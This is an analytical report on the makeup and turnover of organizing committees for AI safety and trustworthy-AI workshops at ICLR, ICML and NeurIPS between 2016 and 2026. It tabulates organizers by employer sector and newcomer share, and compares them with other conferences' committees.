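In 2026, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have at least 20 workshops with some form of "safe", "align" or "trustworthy" in the title. ICLR has 6 among its 40 workshops, Neu and Paquette list 7 among ICML's 44, and NeurIPS has 7 among its 102. Reading the calls for papers would probably rule out some of these, such as ICLR's workshop on representational alignment. One series, Agents in the Wild, has a safety workshop at all three conferences.

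Committees also combine people from different sectors more often than before. Six of the eight committees in the table below include employees of at least two sectors, compared with three of the seven for safety workshops held at these conferences from 2016 to 2022. Team size explains part of the change, because the average committee grew from about six people to nine. If one in five potential organizers worked outside a university, a team of six would include at least one of them 74% of the time, and a team of nine 87%.

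### Eight committees

| Workshop | Date | Organizers | University (of which students) | Industry lab | Safety nonprofit | Other institute or government | Dual post | Unclassified | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), NeurIPS | Dec 2023 | 12 | 8 (6) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 university, 1 dual post, 1 unclassified |
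| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML | Jul 2024 | 9 | 1 (0) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 dual post, 3 unclassified |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS | Dec 2024 | 12 | 6 (4) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 university, 2 industry lab, 1 dual post |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, NeurIPS | Dec 2024 | 6 | 4 (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Technical AI Governance, ICML | Jul 2025 | 8 | 5 (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Agents in the Wild, ICLR | Apr 2026 | 8 | 8 (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
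| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR | Apr 2026 | 8 | 5 (0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 university |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML | Jul 2026 | 8 | 4 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Total | | 71 | 41 (17) | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | |

A dash means that the count does not cover the speakers. The names come from the conference programs, including NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* and ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*. None of these gives employers. ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* does, so that row is the firmest. Most of the other employers, and all the ranks, come from general knowledge, and anyone repeating the count should check them against CVs:

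- **SoLaR 2023**: Usman Anwar (Cambridge, student), Alan Chan (Mila, student), Xin Chen (ETH Zürich, student), Kawin Ethayarajh (Stanford, student), Robert Kirk and Laura Ruis (University College London, students), Jakob Foerster (Oxford), David Krueger (Cambridge), Su Lin Blodgett (Microsoft), Roberta Raileanu (Meta), Samuel Bowman (New York University and Anthropic), Yawen Duan (unclassified)
- **Next Generation of AI Safety**: Alex Beutel, Ian Kivlichan and Shibani Santurkar (OpenAI), Ahmad Beirami and Preethi Lahoti (Google), Beyza Ermis (Cohere For AI), Adina Williams (Meta), Aleksander Madry (MIT and OpenAI), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford)
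- **SoLaR 2024**: Anwar (Cambridge, student), Chen (ETH Zürich, student), Liwei Jiang (Washington, student), Kayo Yin (Berkeley, student), Krueger (Montreal), Abulhair Saparov (Purdue), Chan (Centre for the Governance of AI), Duan (Concordia AI), Kirk (UK AI Safety Institute), Yejin Choi (Washington and Nvidia), Valentina Pyatkin (Washington and the Allen Institute for AI), Maarten Sap (Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI)
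- **Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents**: Alexander Pan (Berkeley, student), Dawn Song (Berkeley), Kimin Lee (KAIST), Bo Li (Illinois), Karthik Narasimhan (Princeton and Sierra, a company that sells AI agents), Isabelle Barrass (Center for AI Safety)
- **Technical AI Governance**: Anka Reuel (Stanford, student), Siddharth Swaroop (Harvard), Fazl Barez, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager (Oxford), Lisa Soder (interface), Ben Bucknall and Carlos Mougan (unclassified)
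- **Agents in the Wild**: Nicholas Crispino, Kyle Montgomery and Vincent Siu (UC Santa Cruz, students), Zhun Wang (Berkeley, student), Yujin Potter and Dawn Song (Berkeley), Ruoxi Jia (Virginia Tech), Chenguang Wang (UC Santa Cruz)
- **Principled Design for Trustworthy AI**: Lily Weng (UC San Diego), Nghia Hoang (Washington State), Tengfei Ma (Stony Brook), Jake Snell (Princeton), Francesco Croce (Aalto), Chandan Singh (Microsoft Research), Subarna Tripathi (Intel), Lam Nguyen (IBM Research)
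- **Trustworthy AI for Good**: Zhijing Jin and David Lie (Toronto), Rada Mihalcea (Michigan), Joan Nwatu (Michigan, student), Milind Tambe (Harvard and Google), Changling Li, Van Q. Truong and Terry J. C. Zhang (unclassified)

The eight workshops are a sample. The table omits at least four others from these years because their full committees still need confirming: Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models (ICLR 2024), Safe Generative AI (NeurIPS 2024), Building Trust in Language Models (ICLR 2025) and Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (NeurIPS 2025). It also omits several 2026 workshops at ICLR and ICML for the same reason. The table cannot include the NeurIPS 2026 workshops yet because it counts organizers under their employer on the day of the workshop, and these workshops take place from December 11 to 13.

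Some of the committees are larger than the conferences now allow. Both SoLaR teams had 12 members, and the limit is now eight. ICLR lists ten people for Lifelong Agents, one of its 2026 workshops with "aligning" in the title, although the limit already applied. Advisers may account for the extra names, as ICLR will not count them towards the limit until 2027.

### Nonprofits work mostly from outside the committees

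Staff of safety nonprofits held three of these 71 seats (4%), compared with three of the 40 seats (7.5%) at the safety workshops from 2016 to 2022. One or two people could reverse that difference, so it is only weak evidence that the nonprofits' share fell, but it does not suggest a rise.

Barrass, Chan and Duan hold the three seats, though two of their employers could be classified differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan worked, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It counts as a safety nonprofit because its research is mainly about avoiding serious risks. Duan's employer, Concordia AI, is a Beijing organization that works on AI safety but calls itself a social enterprise, so a strict reader might count it as a company.

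Two people in the unclassified column could add to the nonprofit total. Duan had ties to both Cambridge and Concordia AI around the time of the 2023 workshop. Bucknall moved from GovAI, a nonprofit, to Oxford, but it is unclear whether he had done so by the governance workshop in July 2025. Oxford Talks' *Ben Bucknall* lists him as a research scholar at GovAI in October 2024, while MATS's undated *Benjamin Bucknall* describes him as an Oxford doctoral student who had recently left GovAI. Counting both men as nonprofit staff would bring the total to five seats, or 7%, about the same share as before.

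Nonprofits were more active in roles other than organizing. MIRI, which had two of the six organizers at ICML 2016, had no one on any of the eight committees. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by its governance team at ICML's second workshop on technical AI governance, in July 2026. Their topics include whether training a model across scattered data centers would undermine controls on computing power, and how states might lose the option of governing AI if they delay.

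Open Philanthropy paid for part of the first governance workshop. Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* reproduces the record of a $12,545 grant to ICML, made in June 2025 under the funder's program on risks from advanced AI. The record also links the workshop to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers working on such risks. None of the eight organizers worked for either organization.

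FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, organized its own event. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports that 129 people met on July 21, just before ICML opened in the same city. There were 11 invited speakers, including Stuart Russell and Jan Leike, and 12 lightning talks. A nonprofit that runs its own event needs no approval from conference chairs and can choose its guests, but it gives up the wider audience that drew the Center for AI Safety to NeurIPS in 2022.

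### OpenAI and Google staff run one workshop

Five days after the FAR.AI event, ICML hosted Next Generation of AI Safety. Seven of its nine organizers worked for companies, an eighth (Madry) divided his time between MIT and OpenAI, and only Hashimoto had a purely academic post. No earlier safety workshop at these conferences had as large a share of organizers from industry. The previous highest share was at ICLR 2019, where half the committee came from DeepMind.

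Only Ermis's classification is debatable. Cohere For AI described itself as a nonprofit research lab, but the company Cohere set it up and ran it, so its staff count as industry. If she were counted as an employee of some other research institute, companies would still hold six of the nine seats.

The call suited people who build safeguards for products. The organizers wrote on ICML's workshop website that new systems would need work on synthetic data, content moderation and training methods, and that deployment involves trade-offs between safety and "operational efficiency". They hoped people would share data, evaluations and best practices. They invited researchers from academia and industry but did not address policymakers or nonprofits.

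Abdalla and Abdalla warned about this sort of agenda, in which company staff frame safety as an engineering problem. However, a university researcher could have written most of that text, and the organizers accepted papers from well outside their own circle. Their authors include Russell, Jacob Steinhardt and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

Among the organizers, Kivlichan and Beutel co-wrote one accepted paper, Madry co-wrote another, and Williams co-wrote two. Current NeurIPS rules would not allow any of these submissions. The program does not list rejections, so it is impossible to tell from it whether these papers displaced others.

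OpenAI, Anthropic and Google staff, including those with dual posts, held eight of the 71 seats, six of them on this workshop's committee. Bowman in 2023 and Tambe in 2026, who were both also professors, held the other two.

Of the eighteen invited speakers identified at the workshops in the table, only Been Kim, of Google DeepMind, worked full-time for one of the three companies' AI labs. Rida Qadri worked elsewhere in Google. ICLR lists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg as Harvard professors, but both have also held posts at Google, so two more entries might move to the dual column. Joelle Pineau, whose talk at Next Generation of AI Safety appears in ICML's program, was at both McGill University and Meta.

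The usual picture of company researchers as guest speakers at workshops organized by others therefore fits 2016 and 2017 better than the years since 2023. Lab staff may have spoken more often at the workshops missing from the table.

### A government institute gets a seat

The UK government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It tests advanced models and researches their risks. Robert Kirk, an organizer of SoLaR 2024, worked there by December 2024, so that workshop's committee is the first in this count to include an employee of a government AI institute.

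SoLaR's speakers that year included Hannah Rose Kirk, who was completing a doctorate at Oxford and working at the institute. According to SoLaR, her talk covered two randomized trials and their evidence on how advanced AI affects society, "inside the UK Government".

The Technical AI Governance committee had looser connections with government. MATS reports that Bucknall had been a technical adviser to the UK institute. Mougan appears to have worked for the European Commission's AI Office by mid-2025, but that needs confirming, so he is unclassified. If he did, governments held two of the 71 seats.

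That is fewer than one might expect given how much these institutes publish. Civil servants may find it harder to commit half a year ahead to an event that may not be accepted. The institutes also have other ways to take part, such as the social that the UK institute and the Center for AI Safety held at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Students hold a steady share of the university seats

Students filled 17 of the 41 university seats, or 41%, compared with nine of 18, or half, in 2016 and 2017. If all three unclassified organizers of Trustworthy AI for Good were students, the share for 2023 to 2026 would be 20 of 44, or 45%.

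Counting postdocs along with students doesn't change the result much. Potter, Snell and Swaroop were probably postdocs when their workshops took place, which would bring the combined total to 20 of the 41 seats. In the earlier period, students and Adrian Weller, a researcher without a faculty post, held 12 of 18.

The share of students varied widely between teams. Six of the eight university organizers of SoLaR 2023 were students, and Anwar is listed first in both years. Principled Design for Trustworthy AI had no students. The workshops missing from the averages might raise the overall share of students. For example, the first organizers NeurIPS lists for its 2025 workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models are mostly doctoral students: Canyu Chen, Yue Huang, Zheyuan Liu and Yilun Zhao.

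A committee list also gives little information about who does the work. The organizers of Failure Modes in Agentic AI, a 2026 ICML workshop on how agents go wrong, published each member's job. Zihan Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, is in charge of operations, including submissions, the program and the day of the workshop. Canyu Chen, also a student there, runs the reviewing. Few workshop websites are this specific, but more may become so, since Neu and Paquette rejected proposals whose committees lacked clearly specified roles.

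If this division of work is typical, professors mostly contribute experience and contacts while students run the event. Counting committee seats would then understate how much of the work students do, but it might overstate how much they decide, because the choice of speakers depends heavily on whom the senior members know.

### SoLaR and the university-run workshops

SoLaR 2024 had more nonprofit and government staff than any other committee in the table. Five of its 12 members had a post at a nonprofit or government body: Chan, Duan, Robert Kirk, Pyatkin and Sap. Pyatkin and Sap divided their time between universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a general research nonprofit. By contrast, all eight organizers of Agents in the Wild, at ICLR 2026, came from universities.

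The SoLaR organizers called for papers on bias, privacy, the treatment of crowdworkers, languages with little training data, and the safety and alignment of language models. Philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers had a separate track with its own reviewers. This is practical because a machine learning reviewer may not be able to judge a legal argument. The call cites Abdalla and Abdalla's criticism of technology companies as an example of useful perspectives from other fields.

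According to NeurIPS, the organizers wanted to bring together the AI safety community and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, as well as technical and policy people. They also held a panel with Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune on whether it was socially responsible to keep pursuing more general and capable language models. Few company-run workshops would have put that question on the program in 2024, when several leading companies were openly trying to build such systems.

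The Agents in the Wild organizers chose a narrower subject and described it in technical terms. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking travel or changing code, and their mistakes can be hard to undo. The topics in the organizers' ICLR call include agent safety and alignment, security, privacy, robustness and hallucination (confident but false output). The organizers wanted methods, benchmarks and frameworks, and addressed the call to both academia and industry.

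The first edition drew 235 submissions, according to Agents in the Wild (2026), about two and a half times as many as ICLR workshop organizers had expected on average a year earlier. In the conference program, the organizers called it the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. Whether it was the first depends on how "in the wild" is interpreted, because Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents had covered many of the same topics at NeurIPS in 2024. Dawn Song helped organize both workshops.

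Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, held the next day, is the better academic comparison for speakers. All six of its listed speakers are professors. Their talks dealt with understanding time series, keeping models from forgetting earlier training, and making explanations useful to ordinary chatbot users. SoLaR's five speakers in 2024 included a legal scholar, a researcher on culture and someone running trials inside a government.

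SoLaR's program was just as broad the year before, in 2023, when its committee had no confirmed nonprofit employee. Diyi Yang spoke on culture, Deborah Raji on measuring real harms, Anton Korinek on economic disruption and Andy Zou on inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The founders had chosen the scope before some of them took nonprofit or government jobs, so the workshop's breadth can't be credited to the nonprofit staff.

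Academic organizers can also write broad calls. At ICML 2026, the Trustworthy AI for Good committee invited people working on AI safety, on uses of AI for social good and on policy. No committee member is known to have worked for a safety nonprofit. The abstract for the NeurIPS edition, *Trustworthy AI for Good (AI4GOOD) Workshop*, also mentions the concentration of power and dependence on a few AI providers. Tambe's presence links the workshop to the AAAI ethics series, where he was the only invited speaker in 2017.

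SoLaR has left the three conferences covered here. The *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* took place at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal that October. David Duvenaud, who had helped organize two of the early NIPS workshops, spoke there and argued that alignment alone would not be enough to stop institutions and states from seeking power with advanced AI.

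### How the governance team came together

Technical AI governance means building the tools that rules on AI depend on, such as reliable tests, outside audits and ways of limiting access to a model. ICML hosted the first workshop on it in July 2025. Soder, one of the workshop's two opening speakers, works at interface, a European think tank on technology policy. The think tank said that regulators and companies lack the means to carry out many policies, and that the workshop would bring AI researchers together with people from governance institutions.

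At least three of the eight organizers had written together before. Reuel, Soder and Bucknall surveyed policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with Trond Arne Undheim, according to interface's *Position Paper at ICML*. Soder and Swaroop had also coauthored two posters on liability for AI agents at SoLaR 2024. Coauthors had become organizers for Cooperative AI in 2020 and the NeurIPS safety workshop in 2022 too, but this time they came from a think tank, a nonprofit and several universities.

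ICML's 2026 *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* lists only Soder and Kevin Wei as organizers. Wei was an author at the first workshop. Workshops of this kind usually have more than two organizers, so the list may be incomplete, and the table omits it.

### Different nonprofits at Evaluating Evaluations

The count separates safety nonprofits from others because a single "nonprofit" column can suggest that they all share a point of view. Evaluating Evaluations, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on how to measure the wider effects of generative AI, illustrates the need for this distinction. It is included here for comparison and is not counted in the total.

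EvalEval, the organizers' website, lists people under three headings. The three lead and seven core organizers had these employers:

- **Industry lab**: Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face)
- **University**: Zeerak Talat (MBZUAI), Alberto Lusoli (Simon Fraser), and the students Felix Friedrich (TU Darmstadt), Usman Gohar (Iowa State) and Arjun Subramonian (UCLA)
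- **Unclassified**: Jennifer Mickel, who has a University of Texas email address but no stated employer

None of the ten organizers came from a nonprofit. The nonprofit staff, including Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI, are among the 22 "additional contributors", as is Lama Ahmad of OpenAI. Counting every name on the page would give 32 organizers and wrongly credit these nonprofits with organizers.

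DAIR and MIRI are both small American nonprofits concerned about AI, but for different reasons. DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, studies harms that AI already does to workers and marginalized groups. Gebru has argued that talk of extinction, which is MIRI's central concern, distracts from those harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, has a broader interest in whether data and AI benefit society. A committee with one researcher from DAIR and one from MIRI would have two nonprofit members, but they might disagree with each other more than any other two members.

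Taken literally, the term "safety nonprofit" could include DAIR, because reducing present harms is also a way of reducing risks from AI. This report places DAIR and the Ada Lovelace Institute under other research institutes because neither presents itself as part of the AI safety field. Moving them would not change the table, since neither had an organizer in any of the eight workshops.

### Seats compared with the number of people working on safety

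A sector's share of seats can rise because it has gained influence or simply because it employs more people. The useful comparison divides one share by the other:

representation = share of organizer seats ÷ share of people working on AI safety

A value of 1 means that a sector's share of organizing seats equals its share of the people working on safety. If nonprofits' share of those people grew from 10% to 20% over a few years while their share of seats stayed at 7%, their representation would fall from 0.7 to 0.35.

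There seems to be no yearly headcount of safety researchers divided into these four sectors, partly because nobody agrees on which university researchers to include. Safety nonprofits went from 7.5% of seats to 4%, so their representation relative to their share of the workforce fell unless that share also shrank by more than two-fifths. That is unlikely, since FAR.AI, GovAI as an independent organization and the Center for AI Safety all date from the 2020s, and MIRI's governance team alone had six papers at a single workshop in 2026. If the two doubtful cases are included, a 6% drop in workforce share would be enough to keep their relative representation steady.

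Industry labs held 15% of the seats at the earlier safety workshops and 17% at the recent ones. Without Next Generation of AI Safety, the recent figure is 8%. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many more safety researchers than they did in 2019. Relative to their size, the labs probably do less of the organizing than they used to. They may have less need to organize workshops because their researchers can draw attention to their work by publishing it on the company's website.

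The government figure is the clearest example of how a seat count can mislead. Robert Kirk sat on the SoLaR committee in 2023 as a doctoral student in London and in 2024 as an employee of the AI Safety Institute. Chan was on it first as a student at Mila and then as GovAI staff, and Duan also served in both years. SoLaR's confirmed nonprofit and government seats rose from zero to three, but all three were held by these returning members, at least two of whom had moved into those sectors by changing jobs.

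## How often the same people returned

The count so far covers 15 safety workshops at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, seven from 2016 to 2022 and eight from 2023 to 2026. Of the 88 people who organized them, 74 served once. The other 14 held a third of the 111 organizer seats. Six people organized SoLaR in both 2023 and 2024, which is unusual given how few organizers returned.

These totals hide a large change over time, which two measures bring out:

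- **Committee overlap** is the number of people on both of two committees divided by the number on either.
- **Newcomer share** is the proportion of a committee's organizers who held no earlier seat in the sample.

### Committee overlap with names

Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud organized both the 2016 and the 2017 NIPS workshops. Weller and Liang were only on the first team, and Krueger and Dragan only on the second. The overlap between the two teams is therefore three of seven people, or 0.43.

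The NIPS 2017 and ICLR 2019 committees had 13 members between them and none in common. The ICLR 2019 and NeurIPS 2022 committees had 12 different members between them and shared one, Krakovna. Seventeen people filled the 23 seats on these four committees. Steinhardt held three seats, and Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud and Krakovna held two each, so these five people held 11 of the 23.

Overlap figures look low to readers used to percentages. Two teams of equal size that share half their members score 0.33, the same score as the two SoLaR committees. Teams of different sizes can't reach 1. If all five organizers of the 2022 workshop had come from the eight-person ICLR 2019 team, the overlap would have been only 0.63. Newcomer share doesn't have this problem, and it compares each committee with all the earlier ones instead of one.

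### First-time organizers

| Workshop | Organizers | First-time organizers | Newcomer share | No known earlier role of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Jun 2016 | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| NIPS, Dec 2016 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| ICML, Aug 2017 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| NIPS, Dec 2017 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| ICLR, May 2019 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 7 |
| ICLR, May 2021 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| NeurIPS, Dec 2022 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 |
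| SoLaR, Dec 2023 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 10 |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, Jul 2024 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 6 |
| SoLaR, Dec 2024 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 6 |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, Dec 2024 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 3 |
| Technical AI Governance, Jul 2025 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 6 |
| Agents in the Wild, Apr 2026 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 7 |
| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, Apr 2026 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 7 |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, Jul 2026 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
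| Total after the first workshop | 105 | 82 | 78% | 71 |

Newcomers held five of 14 committee seats (36%) in 2016 and 2017, and 77 of 91 (85%) from 2019 onwards. These counts exclude the first committee, whose members were all newcomers by definition.

Of the 11 people who organized the 2016 and 2017 workshops, only three organized later ones: Weller in 2019, Steinhardt in 2022, and Krueger in 2023 and 2024. Since then, Dawn Song has been an organizer most often, four times between 2021 and 2026.

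The limits introduced by the conferences for 2026 cannot explain the change, because 14 of the 15 organizers at the two ICLR workshops in 2019 and 2021 were already new. The choice of workshops probably explains part of it, since the four early workshops were nearly a single series, while SoLaR is the only later workshop that appears twice in the table. ICML's second governance workshop, left out because its list of organizers may be incomplete, would add at least one returning organizer, Lisa Soder. Adding more workshops from earlier years could lower a committee's newcomer share but not raise it, so each of these percentages is an upper limit.

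One way to compare the two periods is to estimate how large a pool of organizers would produce this much repetition by chance. Two committees of *a* and *b* people, chosen at random from a pool of *N*, share *ab*/*N* people on average. Adding this up over every pair of committees, setting the sum equal to the observed overlap, and solving for *N* gives a rough pool size.

The four early committees form six pairs, which share 14 people in total. The products *ab* add up to 149, so the estimated pool is 149 ÷ 14, or about 11 people. Eleven people took part, so the same small group was sharing the work. The eight recent committees form 27 pairs, not counting the two SoLaR teams as a pair. Those pairs share one person, Song, and the products add up to 2,046, so the estimated pool is about 2,000 people. A second shared person would halve that estimate, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful,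 but the recent teams clearly came from a far larger group.

### Counting every role

A researcher who stops organizing may still review, speak or submit papers. The rule against organizers giving talks at their own workshop also leads people to alternate between organizing and speaking. Committee lists omit this other participation, which was extensive at ICLR 2019.

None of the five NIPS 2017 organizers helped organize the ICLR 2019 workshop 17 months later, but three took part in it. Hadfield-Menell gave an invited talk, Krueger gave a contributed talk, and Steinhardt is listed as a reviewer. All of the six invited speakers from 2017 but Satinder Singh (Goodfellow, Leike, Christiano, Gillian Hadfield and Owain Evans) also appear at ICLR 2019 as speakers, reviewers or authors. In total, eight of the 11 people who organized or gave an invited talk in 2017 came back.

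All four members of the ICML 2017 committee returned at ICLR 2019. Weller was an organizer, Hadfield-Menell spoke, and Steinhardt and Smitha Milli reviewed papers.

The last column of the table counts organizers as newcomers only if they had held no role of any kind at an earlier safety workshop in the sample. This changes the count most for NeurIPS 2022, where two of the five organizers, Hendrycks and Carlini, had never held an organizing seat. Each had a paper accepted at the ICLR 2019 workshop, and Carlini also reviewed for it, so the share of newcomers falls from 40% to zero.

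Nine other first-time organizers had an earlier role:

- Dragan spoke at NIPS 2016 before organizing in 2017.
- Bowman spoke at NeurIPS 2022 before joining the first SoLaR committee.
- Three organizers of Next Generation of AI Safety had taken part in an ICLR workshop. Hashimoto was a reviewer in 2019. In 2021 Madry gave an invited talk and Ahmad Beirami co-wrote a paper presented as a contributed talk, according to ICLR.
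- Kimin Lee, an organizer of Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, co-wrote Hendrycks's 2019 paper.
- Soder and Swaroop presented posters at SoLaR 2024 before organizing the governance workshop.
- Francesco Croce, an organizer of Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, gave a contributed talk at ICLR 2021.

When all roles are counted, the share of newcomers after the first workshop falls from 78% to 68%. The true share is probably even lower, because complete lists of reviewers and authors are available for only a few of the workshops.

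Counting only committee members can understate how often people returned. Krueger was an organizer in December 2017, gave a contributed talk in May 2019, was an invited speaker in December 2022, and was an organizer of SoLaR in 2023 and 2024. He is on no committee list for the six years between 2017 and 2023, but he took part in two of the sample's three workshops from that period.

Counting repeated names can also overstate continuity. The ICLR 2019 workshop had 44 reviewers and more than 100 authors, so an active robustness researcher could easily be on one of those lists without having any lasting connection to the workshops. Carlini, who publishes widely on attacks against models, might have appeared in 2019 no matter who organized it.

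However, the length of the lists does not fully explain why the same people reappeared. The same lists include five of the six invited speakers from 2017, but only two of the seven from NIPS 2016, Goodfellow and Kochenderfer. More of the 2017 speakers worked on long-term safety.

### New people and new employers

A sector's share of committee seats can rise because new people join from that sector or because existing organizers take jobs in it. Comparing members' names across two sets of committees separates these causes.

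The workshops of 2016 and 2017 had 20 organizer seats in total, as did the three held from 2019 to 2022. People from industry labs held none of the seats in the first period and six in the second. Five people filled those six seats: Chiappa, Jiang, Uesato, Carlini and Krakovna, who served twice. None of them had organized the 2016 or 2017 workshops, so the whole increase came from newcomers. Weller and Steinhardt, the two organizers who returned from the first period, had not moved to companies.

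Earlier appearances don't change this result, because Uesato and Carlini both already worked in industry when they first appeared in these records. NeurIPS (2018) lists Uesato at DeepMind and Carlini at Google Brain as reviewers for a December 2018 workshop on security in machine learning.

At SoLaR, by contrast, the whole rise in nonprofit and government seats came from returning members, most of whom had changed jobs.

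Hendrycks appears in the committee lists as a new arrival from a nonprofit, but he had submitted papers as a Berkeley student in 2019 and 2021, before he changed employer and became an organizer. A funder that wants to know whether nonprofits are bringing new people into the workshops would get a different answer from the committee lists than from a record that also includes submissions.

The table covers Hendrycks and four other people. As in the earlier tables, most of the employers are listed from general knowledge, and so are the dates of the later moves.

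| Person | 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford student; organizer of all four workshops | Stanford; organizer of two security workshops, reviewer at ICLR. Joined Berkeley's faculty in 2019 | Berkeley; organizer, NeurIPS 2022 | Author, ICML 2024. Co-founded the nonprofit Transluce in 2024 |
| David Krueger | Montreal student; organizer, NIPS 2017 | Montreal student; contributed talk, ICLR 2019 | Cambridge faculty; speaker, NeurIPS 2022 | Cambridge, then Montreal; organizer of SoLaR in 2023 and 2024 |
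| Dan Hendrycks | No recorded role | Berkeley student; author at ICLR and organizer of a robustness workshop, both 2019 | Author, ICLR 2021. Director of the Center for AI Safety by the time he helped organize NeurIPS 2022 | No seat |
| Nicholas Carlini | No recorded role | Google Brain; reviewer in 2018 and 2019, author in 2019 | Google; organizer, NeurIPS 2022 | No seat. Moved to Anthropic in 2025 |
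| Anca Dragan | Berkeley faculty; speaker in 2016, organizer in 2017 | No recorded role | No recorded role | No seat. Joined Google DeepMind in 2024 |

Three of the five organizers changed sector or took on a role in another one, but only Hendrycks did so before he last organized a workshop. Steinhardt and Dragan did so afterward, so their changes do not affect the count. Carlini changed employer in 2025 but stayed in the same sector, and Krueger spent the whole decade at universities.

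Counting organizers by their 2026 jobs would wrongly give industry labs a seat at NIPS 2017, because Dragan was a Berkeley professor at the time. That error would understate the later growth in industry seats.

### Turnover at other conferences

Most research on turnover covers program committees, which are much larger than workshop organizing teams and do a different job, so comparisons can only be rough.

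Software engineering has the best-developed measures of committee turnover. Bogdan Vasilescu and colleagues studied the health of its conferences in 2014, and Vasilescu's *conference monitor* defines turnover as the fraction of a year's committee who were not on it the year before. By this measure, a person who skips a year counts as new when they return. Duvenaud would count as new at NIPS 2017 because he had missed ICML that August, although he had been an organizer the previous December.

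Between successive editions in the sample, the measure was 40% for NIPS 2016, 25% for ICML 2017, 60% for NIPS 2017 and 50% for SoLaR 2024. ICSME, a software maintenance conference, requires at least 30% of its main program committee to be new each year, a requirement three of the four workshops would meet. ICSME also bars anyone from serving more than three times in a row. Steinhardt organized four workshops in a row, but within 18 months.

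The 50% for SoLaR is close to the figure for well-regarded conferences. *Analyzing the evolution and diversity of SBES Program Committee* (Pacheco, Wiese and colleagues, 2020) cites Vasilescu's study, which found turnover above 50% at the most reputable ones. The committee of the Brazilian Symposium on Software Engineering (SBES) changed more slowly. People who had never served before made up 29% of it in 2016, the highest share in ten years, and less than 11% in 2012, 2013 and 2019.

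Pacheco and colleagues give 11% as the overall share of new members, which is hard to reconcile with their yearly figures. They report between 18% and 29% for six of the ten years, which brings the ten-year average to at least 13.5% even if nobody new joined in the other four. Twelve of the 22 people who joined in 2016 left the following year, so a committee can recruit many new members while its core stays the same.

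The organizing teams of ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, are a closer comparison. *Who Runs ACM RecSys?*, a blog post by a member of the conference's steering committee, covers 20 years of its organizers. First-time organizers filled 45% of the places from 2019 to 2026, compared with 85% at the safety workshops in the same years. The post's author acknowledges using ChatGPT heavily to write it, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

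*Who Runs ACM RecSys?* also explains that the share of newcomers usually falls over time because the pool of former organizers who could return grows, from just the first team at a conference's second edition to hundreds of people by its twentieth. At the safety workshops, the share of newcomers rose from 36% to 85% even though this pool kept growing, which makes it more likely that the group really widened.

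Another comparison uses seats per person and also covers ReproDB's records of the committees that check the software and data behind papers at computer systems conferences.

| Group | Seats | People | Seats per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety workshops at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, 2016–2026 | 111 | 88 | 1.3 |
| The four from 2016 and 2017 only | 20 | 11 | 1.8 |
| SafeAI and AISafety, 2019–2024 | 95 | 18 | 5.3 |
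| RecSys organizers | 568 | 289 | 2.0 |
| Artifact evaluation at systems conferences | 2,368 | 1,248 | 1.9 |

A longer series gives people more chances to return, so the low figure for safety workshops is partly due to how many were one-off events. SafeAI and AISafety had 11 workshops, compared with 20 years of RecSys, so the number of editions cannot explain their figure. After SafeAI's first edition, only 13 of the two series' 90 seats (14%) went to someone new. That is unusually low for an organizing team, though not far from the Brazilian review committee's low-turnover years.

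Some continuity is also deliberate. *A Bibliometric Study of Asia Pacific Software Engineering Conference* (Kumar, Sripada and Sureka, 2016) lists that conference's two program chairs for each year from 2010 to 2015. In 2011, 2012 and 2013, one of the two had also been a chair the year before, and each of these returning chairs served for exactly two years. This gives a year-to-year overlap of 0.33, the same as SoLaR's. This kind of handover keeps someone on the team who knows how the event works, and few people would take it as a sign of a closed group.

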